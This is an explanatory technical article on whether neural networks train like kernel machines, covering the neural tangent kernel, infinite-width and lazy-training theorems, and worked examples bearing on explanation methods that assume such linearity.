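# Neural networks as kernel machines during training, and the explanation methods that rely on it

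## What it means for a model to be linear in a feature space

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "dog". Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs on known examples are correct. A kernel machine, an older and simpler kind of model, compares a new input with its training examples and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by its own weight. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, kernel machines dominated machine learning until 2012, when AlexNet, a deep network, won an image recognition contest.

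Theorists have proved that certain idealised networks, with infinitely wide layers, are equivalent to kernel machines throughout their training. Researchers dispute how far this applies to the networks people use in practice. The question matters for explaining a network's predictions, because a kernel machine's output is a sum whose terms one can inspect. Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that reducing networks to kernel methods "somehow allows us to isolate the engine of what's going on". Several explanation methods rely on such a reduction.

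### Networks and their training

The function f(x; θ) gives the output of a network, where x is the input and θ is the list of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

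Training needs examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ, and a loss L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), a list of the slopes of the loss in each parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

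θ ← θ − ε∇L(θ)

Here ε is the learning rate, a small positive number. In a deep network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others, so the final list of parameters θ has no obvious interpretation.

### Feature maps, kernels and two ways to write one model

Suppose someone wants to tell cats from dogs by the size of the snout and the size of the ears. On a chart of the two measurements, no straight line may separate the animals. One remedy is to compute a third number, say snout size times ear size, and look for a flat boundary in three dimensions instead. A feature map φ(x) is a rule of this kind: it turns an input into a list of numbers, its features. A linear model then gives each feature a weight and adds up:

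f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the traditional hope behind such models, which is that if the designer does all the complicated work in choosing φ, the rest will be simple to train and easy to interpret.

A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their features, K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. This is the standard definition, and Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, build their review of the field on it. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

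f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The general form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) also allows a constant term and a final nonlinear function. In an ordinary kernel machine, the kernel K and the weights aᵢ do not depend on the new input x.

The linear model and the kernel machine are one model in two notations, and an example with two training points is enough to see it. Let the input be a single number x, and let φ(x) = (x, x²). The training data ask for an output of 2 at x = 1 and again 2 at x = 2. In terms of features, the weights must satisfy

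w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 2,

which gives w = (3, −1) and so f(x) = 3x − x². In terms of examples, the kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′², with values K(1, 1) = 2, K(1, 2) = 6 and K(2, 2) = 20. The weights on the examples must satisfy

2a₁ + 6a₂ = 2 and 6a₁ + 20a₂ = 2,

which gives a = (7, −2) and so f(x) = 7K(x, 1) − 2K(x, 2). Multiplied out, this is 3x − x² again. At the new input x = 3 the feature version computes 9 − 9 = 0, and the example version computes 84 − 84 = 0.

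The two versions must agree because of how gradient descent changes the weights. In a linear model, the slope of the output with respect to the weights is φ(x), so each training example changes w by a multiple of its own feature list. If w starts at zero, it remains a sum a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ) at every step, where aᵢ is the total of the multiples added for example i. Taking the inner product of that sum with φ(x) gives the kernel machine. In the example, w = 7 × (1, 1) − 2 × (2, 4) = (3, −1). If w starts somewhere else, the prediction keeps an extra term from the starting point.

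*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the same result algebraically for a model that minimises squared error. To find the weights on the examples, one inverts the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and multiplies the inverse by the vector of correct outputs. The feature version can make predictions without the training data once w is known. The example version needs the training data for every prediction, but it uses only the inner products of features, not the features themselves.

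A feature map can be very rich even when its kernel is easy to compute. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features, yet computing it takes one squared distance and one exponential. A kernel machine with this kernel is a sum of bumps, one centred on each training input and pointing up or down according to the sign of aᵢ, and this sum can curve a great deal. Hofmann and colleagues give a simple classifier that assigns a new input to the class whose average feature list is nearer. The boundary between the classes is flat in the feature space but can bend in the original input space, where the rule compares the new input's average similarity to each class after a constant is added.

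### Three senses of "linear"

Calling a model linear is ambiguous without saying what it is linear in. It may be linear in the input, so that its graph over x is a straight line or a flat sheet. It may be linear in the parameters, so that doubling all of them doubles the output. Or it may be linear in a feature space, so that a fixed map φ computes features from the input and the output is a weighted sum of them. Small models with a single number as input are enough to show how these differ.

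| Model (parameters) | Linear in the input? | Linear in the parameters? | Linear in a fixed feature space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wx (w) | yes | yes | yes, with φ(x) = x |
| w₁x + w₂x² (w₁, w₂) | no | yes | yes, with φ(x) = (x, x²) |
| abx (a, b) | yes | no | yes, with φ(x) = x and weight ab |
| b·max(0, x − c) (b, c) | no | no | not with any finite list of features |

Statisticians call a model linear when it is linear in its parameters. Any such model is also linear in a feature space, with the parameters as the weights. The converse is false. In abx, for example, the weight on the feature x is ab, a product of two parameters. Deep networks contain many such products. The last model in the table is a single ReLU unit with an adjustable threshold c. Training can move c, which changes the feature itself.

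Without the word "fixed", the third sense would apply to every function, because any function is linear in a feature space whose only feature is that function. A finished network is also trivially linear in the activations of its last hidden layer, because its output is a weighted sum of them. Someone who calls a network a kernel machine is making a stronger claim, that one can specify a feature map that stays the same while training chooses the weights.

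This distinction caused confusion when *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) proposed that ReLU networks come to contain an approximately linear model. In the comments on *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, one reader asked whether the claim was that deep neural networks (DNNs) are linear, and objected that linear models cannot do what deep networks do. Another remarked that the network is only locally linear. That is true of ReLU networks as functions of the input x. Around a typical input, the output is a straight-line function of x as long as no unit switches on or off, and a different function applies elsewhere. The reply was that "linear" meant globally linear in the feature space, after a fixed map of the inputs, which describes a kernel machine.

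### Three kinds of explanation

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that credit a prediction to training data, to parts of the input, or to components inside the model. They find that all three kinds use the same few techniques: perturbing something and observing the output, taking gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. A linear model is thus already the usual substitute for the network. The explanations discussed here credit training examples, credit parts of the input, or list the features a network has learned.

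Data attribution assigns credit for a prediction to training examples, based on how the prediction would change if the model were retrained with an example removed or reweighted. For the small model above, this takes one line of arithmetic. Without the example at x = 2, gradient descent from zero would end at w = (1, 1), and the prediction at x = 3 would rise from 0 to 12. Without the example at x = 1, it would rise to 4.2. These changes differ from the terms 84 and −84 in the kernel sum because removing one example also changes the weight on the other. Deep networks have no such formula, so the direct method is to retrain once for every example removed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Shapley value, a fairer scheme from game theory, averages over all subsets of the training set, of which there are 2ⁿ for n examples.

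Feature attribution splits a single prediction into contributions from parts of the input, such as pixels or words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates this from the causal question of what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world, which most attribution methods do not answer without further assumptions about where the data come from. The split is easy if a model is linear in its input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) names the two natural choices, the coefficient wⱼ for the importance of input j in general and wⱼxⱼ for its share in one prediction.

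A deep network has no single coefficient for a pixel, since the slope of the output with respect to that pixel changes from image to image. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), handles this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. The pixels' contributions then sum to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the input, but someone has to choose the baseline. A kernel machine's slope can also change with the input. For example, the slope of 3x − x² is 1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 3, although the weights on the features x and x² are fixed. Because a kernel machine's coefficients apply to features, explaining its output in terms of the input requires another rule for assigning the features' contributions to the input.

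A list of learned features describes what the model has picked up in general, rather than explaining one prediction. In a linear model built by hand, that list is φ, and the weights show how the model uses each feature. When there are too many features to read, the few combinations that matter most can be found from the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training inputs. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the small example, the eigenvalues are about 21.8 and 0.18, so about 99 per cent of the total squared length of the two feature lists lies along one mixture, with x and x² in a ratio of roughly 1 to 1.9.

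For a deep network, φ is not given in advance, and a single hidden unit need not match anything a person would call a feature. Some researchers therefore apply the same eigenvector analysis to the neural tangent kernel, a kernel whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines a network's "feature" as an eigenfunction of this kernel, the function counterpart of an eigenvector. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the kernel's leading eigenvectors to look for features in trained networks, including a small language model.

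### The argument in four steps

If a deep network were a kernel machine, the methods that work on the small example could also be applied to the network. Domingos argues that the weights of a deep network are in effect a superposition of its training examples, much as (3, −1) was a sum of two feature lists, and that knowing this makes networks far easier to interpret. Satkiewicz applies similar reasoning to images, with a method that traces a class score back to the pixels. His conclusion depends on the hypothesis that the network's patterns of active and inactive units largely settle during training.

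1. A very wide network trains like a kernel machine. Its parameters move so little that the neural tangent kernel stays almost constant.
2. Real networks, whose width is limited, settle into a fixed feature space early in training. From then on, training mainly adjusts the weights on features that are already in place.
3. One can explain a model that is linear in a feature space through that space, because its output is a sum with one term for each feature or, equally, one for each training example.
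4. Attribution methods built on this linearity are therefore faithful: they correctly say how the network's output depends on the training example, the part of the input or the learned feature that they credit.

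## Why a very wide network trains like a linear model

Every network trained by gradient descent has a kernel, whatever its size. This follows from calculus alone. Gradient descent uses the errors on the training examples to change the parameters, which changes the outputs, and the kernel relates the errors to the changes in the outputs. In an ordinary network, this kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that it stays constant in a certain kind of infinitely wide network, and the first step of the argument is based on their theorem.

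### From errors to a kernel

Take a network f(x; θ) with a single output, n training examples, and the squared loss

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Write eᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, and e for the list of all n errors. When the learning rate is very small, gradient descent follows an almost smooth curve. Theorists usually study the curve itself, which they call gradient flow. The parameters then move continuously in time t, straight down the slope of the loss:

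dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) = −Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

The second equality follows from the chain rule. Each training example moves the parameters along the gradient of the network's output on that example, in proportion to the network's error on it.

Now consider the output at any input x, whether or not x belongs to the training set. It changes only because the parameters change, so its speed is the inner product of its gradient with the velocity of the parameters:

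df(x)/dt = ⟨∇f(x; θ), dθ/dt⟩ = −Σᵢ ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(xᵢ; θ)⟩ eᵢ

The inner product inside the sum is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩

The linear model has one feature for every parameter of the network. If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. If K(x, x′) is zero, training on x′ has no immediate effect on the output at x.

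The right answers yᵢ do not change, so each error changes exactly as fast as the corresponding output. Applying the formula to the n training inputs gives

de/dt = −K e

where K now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. This equation is exact for any differentiable network under gradient flow. It does not yet make the network a kernel machine, because K depends on θ, and θ is moving.

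### Large eigenvalues first

If K kept its initial value, the equation would have the solution e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0). The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ would then shrink by the factor exp(−λt), independently of the other parts. Training would remove the error fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and would not reduce it along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero.

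In the two-example model with features x and x², the error shrinks at very uneven rates. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about 21.8 and 0.18, and both target outputs are 2. If the outputs start at zero, then after half a unit of time the error along the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue has fallen by a factor of more than 50,000, while the error along the other has fallen by only 9 per cent. The model outputs 0.83 at x = 1 and 2.35 at x = 2. At time 10 the outputs are 1.80 and 2.06, and they don't come within about 0.01 of the target until around time 25. The smallest eigenvalue sets the speed of convergence, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) also points out for networks in the infinite-width limit.

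In practice, training takes discrete steps. A step with learning rate ε multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ελ, so the error grows in size if ελ exceeds 2. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how many steps training takes at that rate.

To examine these speeds, Jacot and colleagues computed the three leading eigenvalues for 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the kernel of a network with 10,000 units in each hidden layer and obtained 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so a wide network would correct an error shared by all its outputs about 42 times faster than an error along the next eigenvector. They saw this as a reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, because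 the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

They also tested the theory by training networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial outputs only along the second eigenvector. If the kernel stays constant, the outputs should move to such a target in a straight line. The wider the network, the less its outputs strayed from that line.

### The infinite-width theorem

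The theorem applies to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, divides them by the square root of the previous layer's width, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Jacot and colleagues first proved that the NTK at the start of training becomes deterministic as the hidden layers widen: every random draw of the weights gives the same kernel in the limit. Averaging is the reason. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(⟨wᵣ, x⟩), where σ is the nonlinear function and σ′ its slope. Its NTK is

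K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵣ [σ(⟨wᵣ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵣ, x′⟩) + aᵣ² σ′(⟨wᵣ, x⟩) σ′(⟨wᵣ, x′⟩) ⟨x, x′⟩]

The first product comes from the output weights aᵣ and the second from the hidden weights wᵣ. The whole expression is an average over m independent random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value. For ReLU units that value has a simple formula. If α is the angle between x and x′, then

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [sin α + 2(π − α) cos α] / 2π

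For two inputs of length one, the kernel is 1 if they point the same way, 0.47 at an angle of 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Deeper networks also have a limiting kernel, computed layer by layer, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variances at initialisation. Because the training labels don't affect the kernel, it measures similarity the same way whether the task is to recognise digits or to tell cats from dogs.

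By the same theorem, the NTK stays at its limiting value over any fixed stretch of training time as the widths go to infinity. K is then constant in the equation de/dt = −K e, so the solution above applies to the network itself. In an experiment with four-layer networks, the kernel visibly grew within 200 steps when the hidden layers had 500 units, but stayed almost fixed when they had 10,000.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result from gradient flow to ordinary gradient descent, and from a fixed stretch of time to the whole of training. They compared the network with its linearised network around the initial parameters θ₀:

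f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training and whose weights are the changes in the parameters. The initial output is an offset that depends on x but stays fixed during training. If one trains the network and its linearised version on the same data, their outputs differ by at most a constant divided by √m throughout training, with high probability over the initial weights. The same bound, with another constant, holds for the total change in the NTK.

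The proof rests on two facts that support each other. As long as the kernel stays near its initial value, the errors shrink exponentially. This limits how far the parameters move in total, and in a wide network a move of that length barely changes the gradients, so the kernel stays near its initial value. The argument requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive and the network to be wide enough. In the proof, the required width grows as the inverse fourth power of that eigenvalue, so halving the eigenvalue multiplies the required width by 16 if the other constants stay the same.

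The theory became popular because it simplifies the optimization problem. The loss of a deep network is generally a highly non-convex function of its parameters, so gradient descent might get stuck before reaching a global minimum. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the NTK approximation replaces this with a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one.

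### The function that training arrives at

With K constant, one can write down what the network will have learned without training it. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values K(x, xᵢ) between a new input and the training inputs, y the list of right answers, and f₀ the list of initial outputs on the training inputs. At time t the output is

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) (y − f₀)

where I is the identity matrix. As training continues indefinitely, the exponential vanishes and leaves

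f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

With a = K⁻¹(y − f₀), the learned function is f₀(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ), which is a kernel machine plus the initial output. At each training input, this function equals the target exactly.

The trained network therefore equals kernel regression plus a term that depends on its initial output f₀(x). In this scaling, f₀(x) is random, with a Gaussian distribution whose size does not depend on the width, so two very wide networks with different initial weights agree on the training data but can disagree everywhere else. Averaging over many random starts removes the extra term, because f₀ averages to zero, and the mean prediction is the kernel regression k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this average is the more fundamental object, since no single random start is preferable to another. Choosing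 initial weights that make f₀ zero also removes the term.

Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units and 128 training examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training.

### What the theorems assume

The two theorems need slightly different conditions.

| Condition | Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's theorem | Lee, Xiao and colleagues' theorem |
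|---|---|---|
| Architecture | fully connected, fixed depth, linear output layer | the same |
| Scaling of weights | division by √width in every layer, standard normal start | the same, or the usual scaling with a learning rate proportional to 1/width |
| Nonlinear function | bounded slope and bounded second derivative | bounded slope, which itself changes at a bounded rate |
| Steps | infinitely small, on the full data set | also finite, below a threshold of 2/(λ_min + λ_max) |
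| Loss | any whose total push on the outputs stays bounded, such as squared error | squared error |
| Widths | to infinity one layer after another | to infinity together |
| Training time | any fixed, finite length | unlimited |
| Data | a fixed, finite set | a fixed, finite set of distinct inputs in a bounded region |
| Limiting kernel | no condition for constancy; a positive smallest eigenvalue for fitting the data exactly | positive smallest eigenvalue |

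Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix. Jacot and colleagues proved that λ_min is positive if the network has at least one hidden layer, the nonlinear function is not a polynomial, and all inputs have the same norm.

Some common choices don't meet these conditions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so neither theorem about training covers it as stated. Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness condition just made the proof easier, and neither group saw the theory fail in its experiments with ReLU networks.

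Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the right class. The linearised network still has well-defined training equations under this loss, but they have no closed-form solution, so one has to solve them numerically. The raw scores for the classes, called logits, also have no finite values to settle at, and some keep growing for as long as training lasts. If the network and its linearised version already differ before this steady growth begins, the gap becomes much larger later.

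Both theorems fix the depth and the training set before letting the width grow. A network of a given width can still leave the linear regime if the data set is large enough. In experiments with 32 to 4,096 training examples, Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised version grew with the number of examples and shrank with width.

### Why the kernel stays still

A common explanation is that the parameters of a wide network hardly move. With the factor 1/√m in front, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about 1/√m. If each of m weights moves by about 1/√m in the direction that brings the output closer to its target, each changes the output by about 1/m, and together they change it by about 1. So a very wide network can fit its data without any single weight moving much.

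Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) showed in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that this explanation is incomplete. Each of the m parameters moves only 1/√m, but the total distance is √(m × 1/m) = 1, whatever the width. This distance can't shrink as the network widens, because the output still has to move from its initial value to the right answer, and the size of the gradient limits how much the output can change per unit of distance in parameter space. A linear approximation can fail over a distance of 1, so something else must keep the network nearly linear over that whole distance.

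That something is curvature. The next term in the Taylor expansion, after the linear one, is

½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Its spectral norm ‖H‖ is the strongest curvature in any direction. Liu and colleagues proved that within any fixed distance of the start, ‖H‖ falls roughly as 1/√m, while the gradient keeps its size. A network with no curvature at all would be exactly linear in its parameters. They also proved that the NTK is constant if and only if the model is linear in this sense, so a constant kernel and a linear model are the same property under two names.

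A network with one hidden layer shows why widening a network reduces the curvature but not the gradient. Let the input be a single number x, fix the output weights vᵣ at 1 or −1, and train only the hidden weights wᵣ. Each hidden weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries vᵣσ″(wᵣx)x²/√m, where m is the number of hidden units and σ″ is the second derivative of the nonlinear function. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1.

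This account also predicts that width does not help when a nonlinear function is applied to the network's output, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. The function adds a term to the curvature that is proportional to the squared gradient and does not shrink as width grows. Liu and colleagues trained networks with between 30 and a million hidden units on 60 artificial data points in three classes. The NTK of the raw scores became more nearly constant as width grew, but the NTK of the same networks' softmax probabilities changed substantially at every width. The linear model therefore describes a wide classifier's scores but not its probabilities.

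A single narrow layer in an otherwise wide network has a similar effect. When the other hidden layers had 10,000 units each, the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width. Liu and colleagues also proved that gradient descent still brings a sufficiently wide network with a suitable nonlinear output to zero loss. Successful training of a large network is therefore not evidence that its kernel stayed constant.

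### One network under two scalings

A model small enough to solve by hand shows all of this at once, and also shows how much depends on the factor 1/√m. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣwᵣx

with m units and a single number x as input. All the aᵣ and wᵣ start at 1 or −1, and exactly half the products aᵣwᵣ are negative, so the initial output is zero. Training adjusts every aᵣ and every wᵣ until the output at x = 1 equals y, which we take to be positive. This is the model abx from the table of linear models, repeated m times.

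The slope of f(1) in aᵣ is wᵣ/√m, and its slope in wᵣ is aᵣ/√m. The NTK at x = 1 is the sum of the squares of all these slopes:

K(1, 1) = (1/m) Σᵣ (aᵣ² + wᵣ²)

At the start every square is 1, so K = 2. Under gradient flow, aᵣ moves at a speed proportional to wᵣ, and wᵣ at a speed proportional to aᵣ. In units where the two have the same sign, both grow in size by a common factor g. In units where they have opposite signs, both shrink by the same factor. The output and the kernel become

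f(1) = (√m/2)(g² − 1/g²) and K = g² + 1/g²

Training ends when f(1) = y, which means g² − 1/g² = 2y/√m. Since (g² + 1/g²)² = (g² − 1/g²)² + 4, the kernel at the end is

K = 2√(1 + y²/m)

For y = 1, the kernel grows by 11.8 per cent at m = 4, by 0.5 per cent at m = 100 and by 0.005 per cent at m = 10,000. Each parameter's change falls only as 1/√m, but the kernel's change falls as 1/m because the units that grow and the units that shrink almost cancel. Lee and colleagues measured the kernel's change in ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images, and it also fell at a rate closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m that their theorem guarantees.

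Replacing the factor 1/√m by 1/m, with everything else unchanged, makes the output ½(g² − 1/g²). Training then ends when g² − 1/g² = 2y, which does not depend on the width. The kernel grows from 2/m to (2/m)√(1 + y²) during training. For y = 1, it rises by 41 per cent at every width.

| Width m | Growing weights, factor 1/√m | Kernel, factor 1/√m | Growing weights, factor 1/m | Kernel, factor 1/m |
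|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +27% | +11.8% | +55% | +41% |
| 100 | +5% | +0.5% | +55% | +41% |
| 10,000 | +0.5% | +0.005% | +55% | +41% |

With the factor 1/m, the kernel starts smaller, so training takes longer. Raising the learning rate makes up for the delay but does not change the path the parameters follow, so the 41 per cent figure stays the same.

This is consistent with the argument from curvature, even though the model with the moving kernel has the smaller Hessian. At x = 1 the Hessian's spectral norm is 1/√m under the original factor and only 1/m under the new one. But the gradient is also smaller under the new factor, so the parameters have to travel further to produce the same output. For y = 1 the total distance is about 0.7 at any width under the factor 1/√m, and about 0.66√m under the factor 1/m. The model with the factor 1/m is nearly linear within any fixed distance of its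 starting point, but training moves it far beyond that distance.

Liu and colleagues discuss a criterion from earlier work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that takes both effects into account. The kernel stays nearly constant if

|f₀ − y| × ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than 1. In the example this quantity equals y/(2√m) under the factor 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. Under the factor 1/m it equals y/2 at every width.

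The example is too simple to show what a changing kernel can do. With a single number as input, the NTK is always a constant times xx′, so only its overall size can change, and the learned function is yx under both scalings. In a network with many inputs and ReLU units, training can also change which inputs are similar under the kernel. Great width combined with the factor 1/√m prevents this and puts the network in the lazy training regime. In the mean-field limit, which uses the factor 1/m instead, the parameters of an infinitely wide network still move substantially. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how a network learns features.

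## When the kernel stays fixed and when it changes

A network's kernel can stay fixed even if the network is not wide. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that multiplying the output of almost any differentiable model by a large enough number makes it train like a linear model, which they called lazy training. Width produces lazy training only indirectly, by changing the scale of the output.

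### Lazy training with two parameters

Every smooth model resembles its linearised version at the start of training. Training is lazy if the model stays close to that version throughout. To make training lazy, Chizat and colleagues multiply the model's output by a large factor α and divide the loss by α², which keeps the speed of training about the same. The output has to start at or near zero, and subtracting the initial output from the model ensures this.

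A change of 1/α in the original output changes the scaled output by 1, so the parameters only have to move about 1/α. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of that distance, so it is about 1/α² in the original output and 1/α in the scaled one. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, the gap between the scaled model and its linearised version shrinks at the rate 1/α.

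A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose f(x) = α(ab − 1)x, where a and b both start at 1, is trained to output 1 at x = 1. The two parameters stay equal, and training ends when a² = 1 + 1/α. The NTK at x = 1 is α²(a² + b²), which grows from 2α² to 2α²(1 + 1/α). It doubles if α = 1, grows by 10 per cent if α = 10, and grows by 1 per cent if α = 100.

Such a factor can also come from how the output is scaled with width. Since 1/√m is √m times 1/m, α grew with width in the earlier comparison of the two scalings. Large initial weights have the same effect as a large α, provided the initial output stays small. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases multiplies the output by eight.

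Lazy models are easy to analyse, but they predicted poorly in Chizat and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment, they trained networks of 50 ReLU units to reproduce the output of a three-unit network, using 1,000 examples with 100 input coordinates each. The error on new inputs was higher for networks with larger initial weights, until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network.

They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They set α to 10 million for the lazy versions. After training, every ReLU unit in these versions was on for the same inputs as before.

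| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Widened VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Widened VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Widened ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Widened ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks could not fit their training images, although they had more than enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the kernel's poor conditioning, with some eigenvalues so small that training made almost no progress in the corresponding directions. The low accuracies therefore partly reflect slow training. Two older methods with fixed features, either hand-designed or random, reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent accuracy, so a fixed feature space can do better than the lazy networks did.

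Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) worked directly with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. Chizat and colleagues report that this kernel reached 77.4 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an architecture designed to avoid the conditioning problem. This is 12 to 14 points below the standard networks in the table, but the architectures differ, so the fixed kernel may not account for the whole gap.

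### Infinite width with features that change

Infinitely wide networks can also learn features. For example, networks with a single hidden layer do so in the mean-field limit, with its factor 1/m. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), Greg Yang and Edward Hu constructed such limits for a much broader range of networks by treating the successive steps of gradient descent as one long computation and letting its width go to infinity. According to *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the resulting networks learned useful features and outperformed both finite networks and the NTK. The infinite networks were so hard to compute that Yang and Hu could only test them with very few layers or with linear units.

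One can also get far from the lazy regime by starting with very small weights. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, expanded several kinds of smooth network layer, including attention and convolution, around the point where all weights are zero. In most practical architectures the first term that depends on the weights is quadratic:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ

Here f₀(x) is the output when all weights are zero, wᵢ is the list of weights belonging to unit i, and A(x) is a symmetric matrix that depends on the architecture and the input. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is 2A(x)wᵢ, so the NTK is

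K(x, x′) = 4 Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)A(x′)wᵢ

The kernel is quadratic in the weights. If the weights start near zero, so does the kernel, and it has to grow before the network can learn much.

The model abx shows how different this is from lazy training. If a and b start at 0.01 and the target is 1 at x = 1, the kernel a² + b² grows from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000. Under gradient flow, the output stays below 0.1 until time 3.5 and passes 0.9 by time 5.7. With a constant kernel, the error would have fallen fastest at the start. Ziyin and colleagues use their expansion to explain why real networks also often learn in sudden steps after long plateaus.

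Chizat and colleagues concluded that the networks that perform well in practice are far from the lazy limit, even though the usual recipe for initial weights leads there as width grows. The recipe draws each weight with a variance proportional to one over the width of the previous layer, and they note that networks set up this way must become lazy as all their layers widen without bound. The forum post adds that Yang and Hu's feature-learning limit uses a different scaling from the one in common use. But practical networks have finite widths. Under the usual scaling, Lee and colleagues' theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to the width, and practical learning rates are not chosen that way.

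### Why a frozen kernel cannot learn or transfer features

Feature learning means that hidden units come to respond to something useful for the task, such as curves, grammatical structure or cats. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that this can't happen in the lazy limit or in Gaussian process (GP) models, which describe the random functions that infinitely wide networks compute before training.

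A very wide network can fit its data without any single weight moving much, because its output adds up so many hidden units that a tiny helpful change in each is enough. This change shrinks to zero as the width grows, so a unit that detects cars after training must have detected them before training. Random initial weights are extremely unlikely to produce such a unit.

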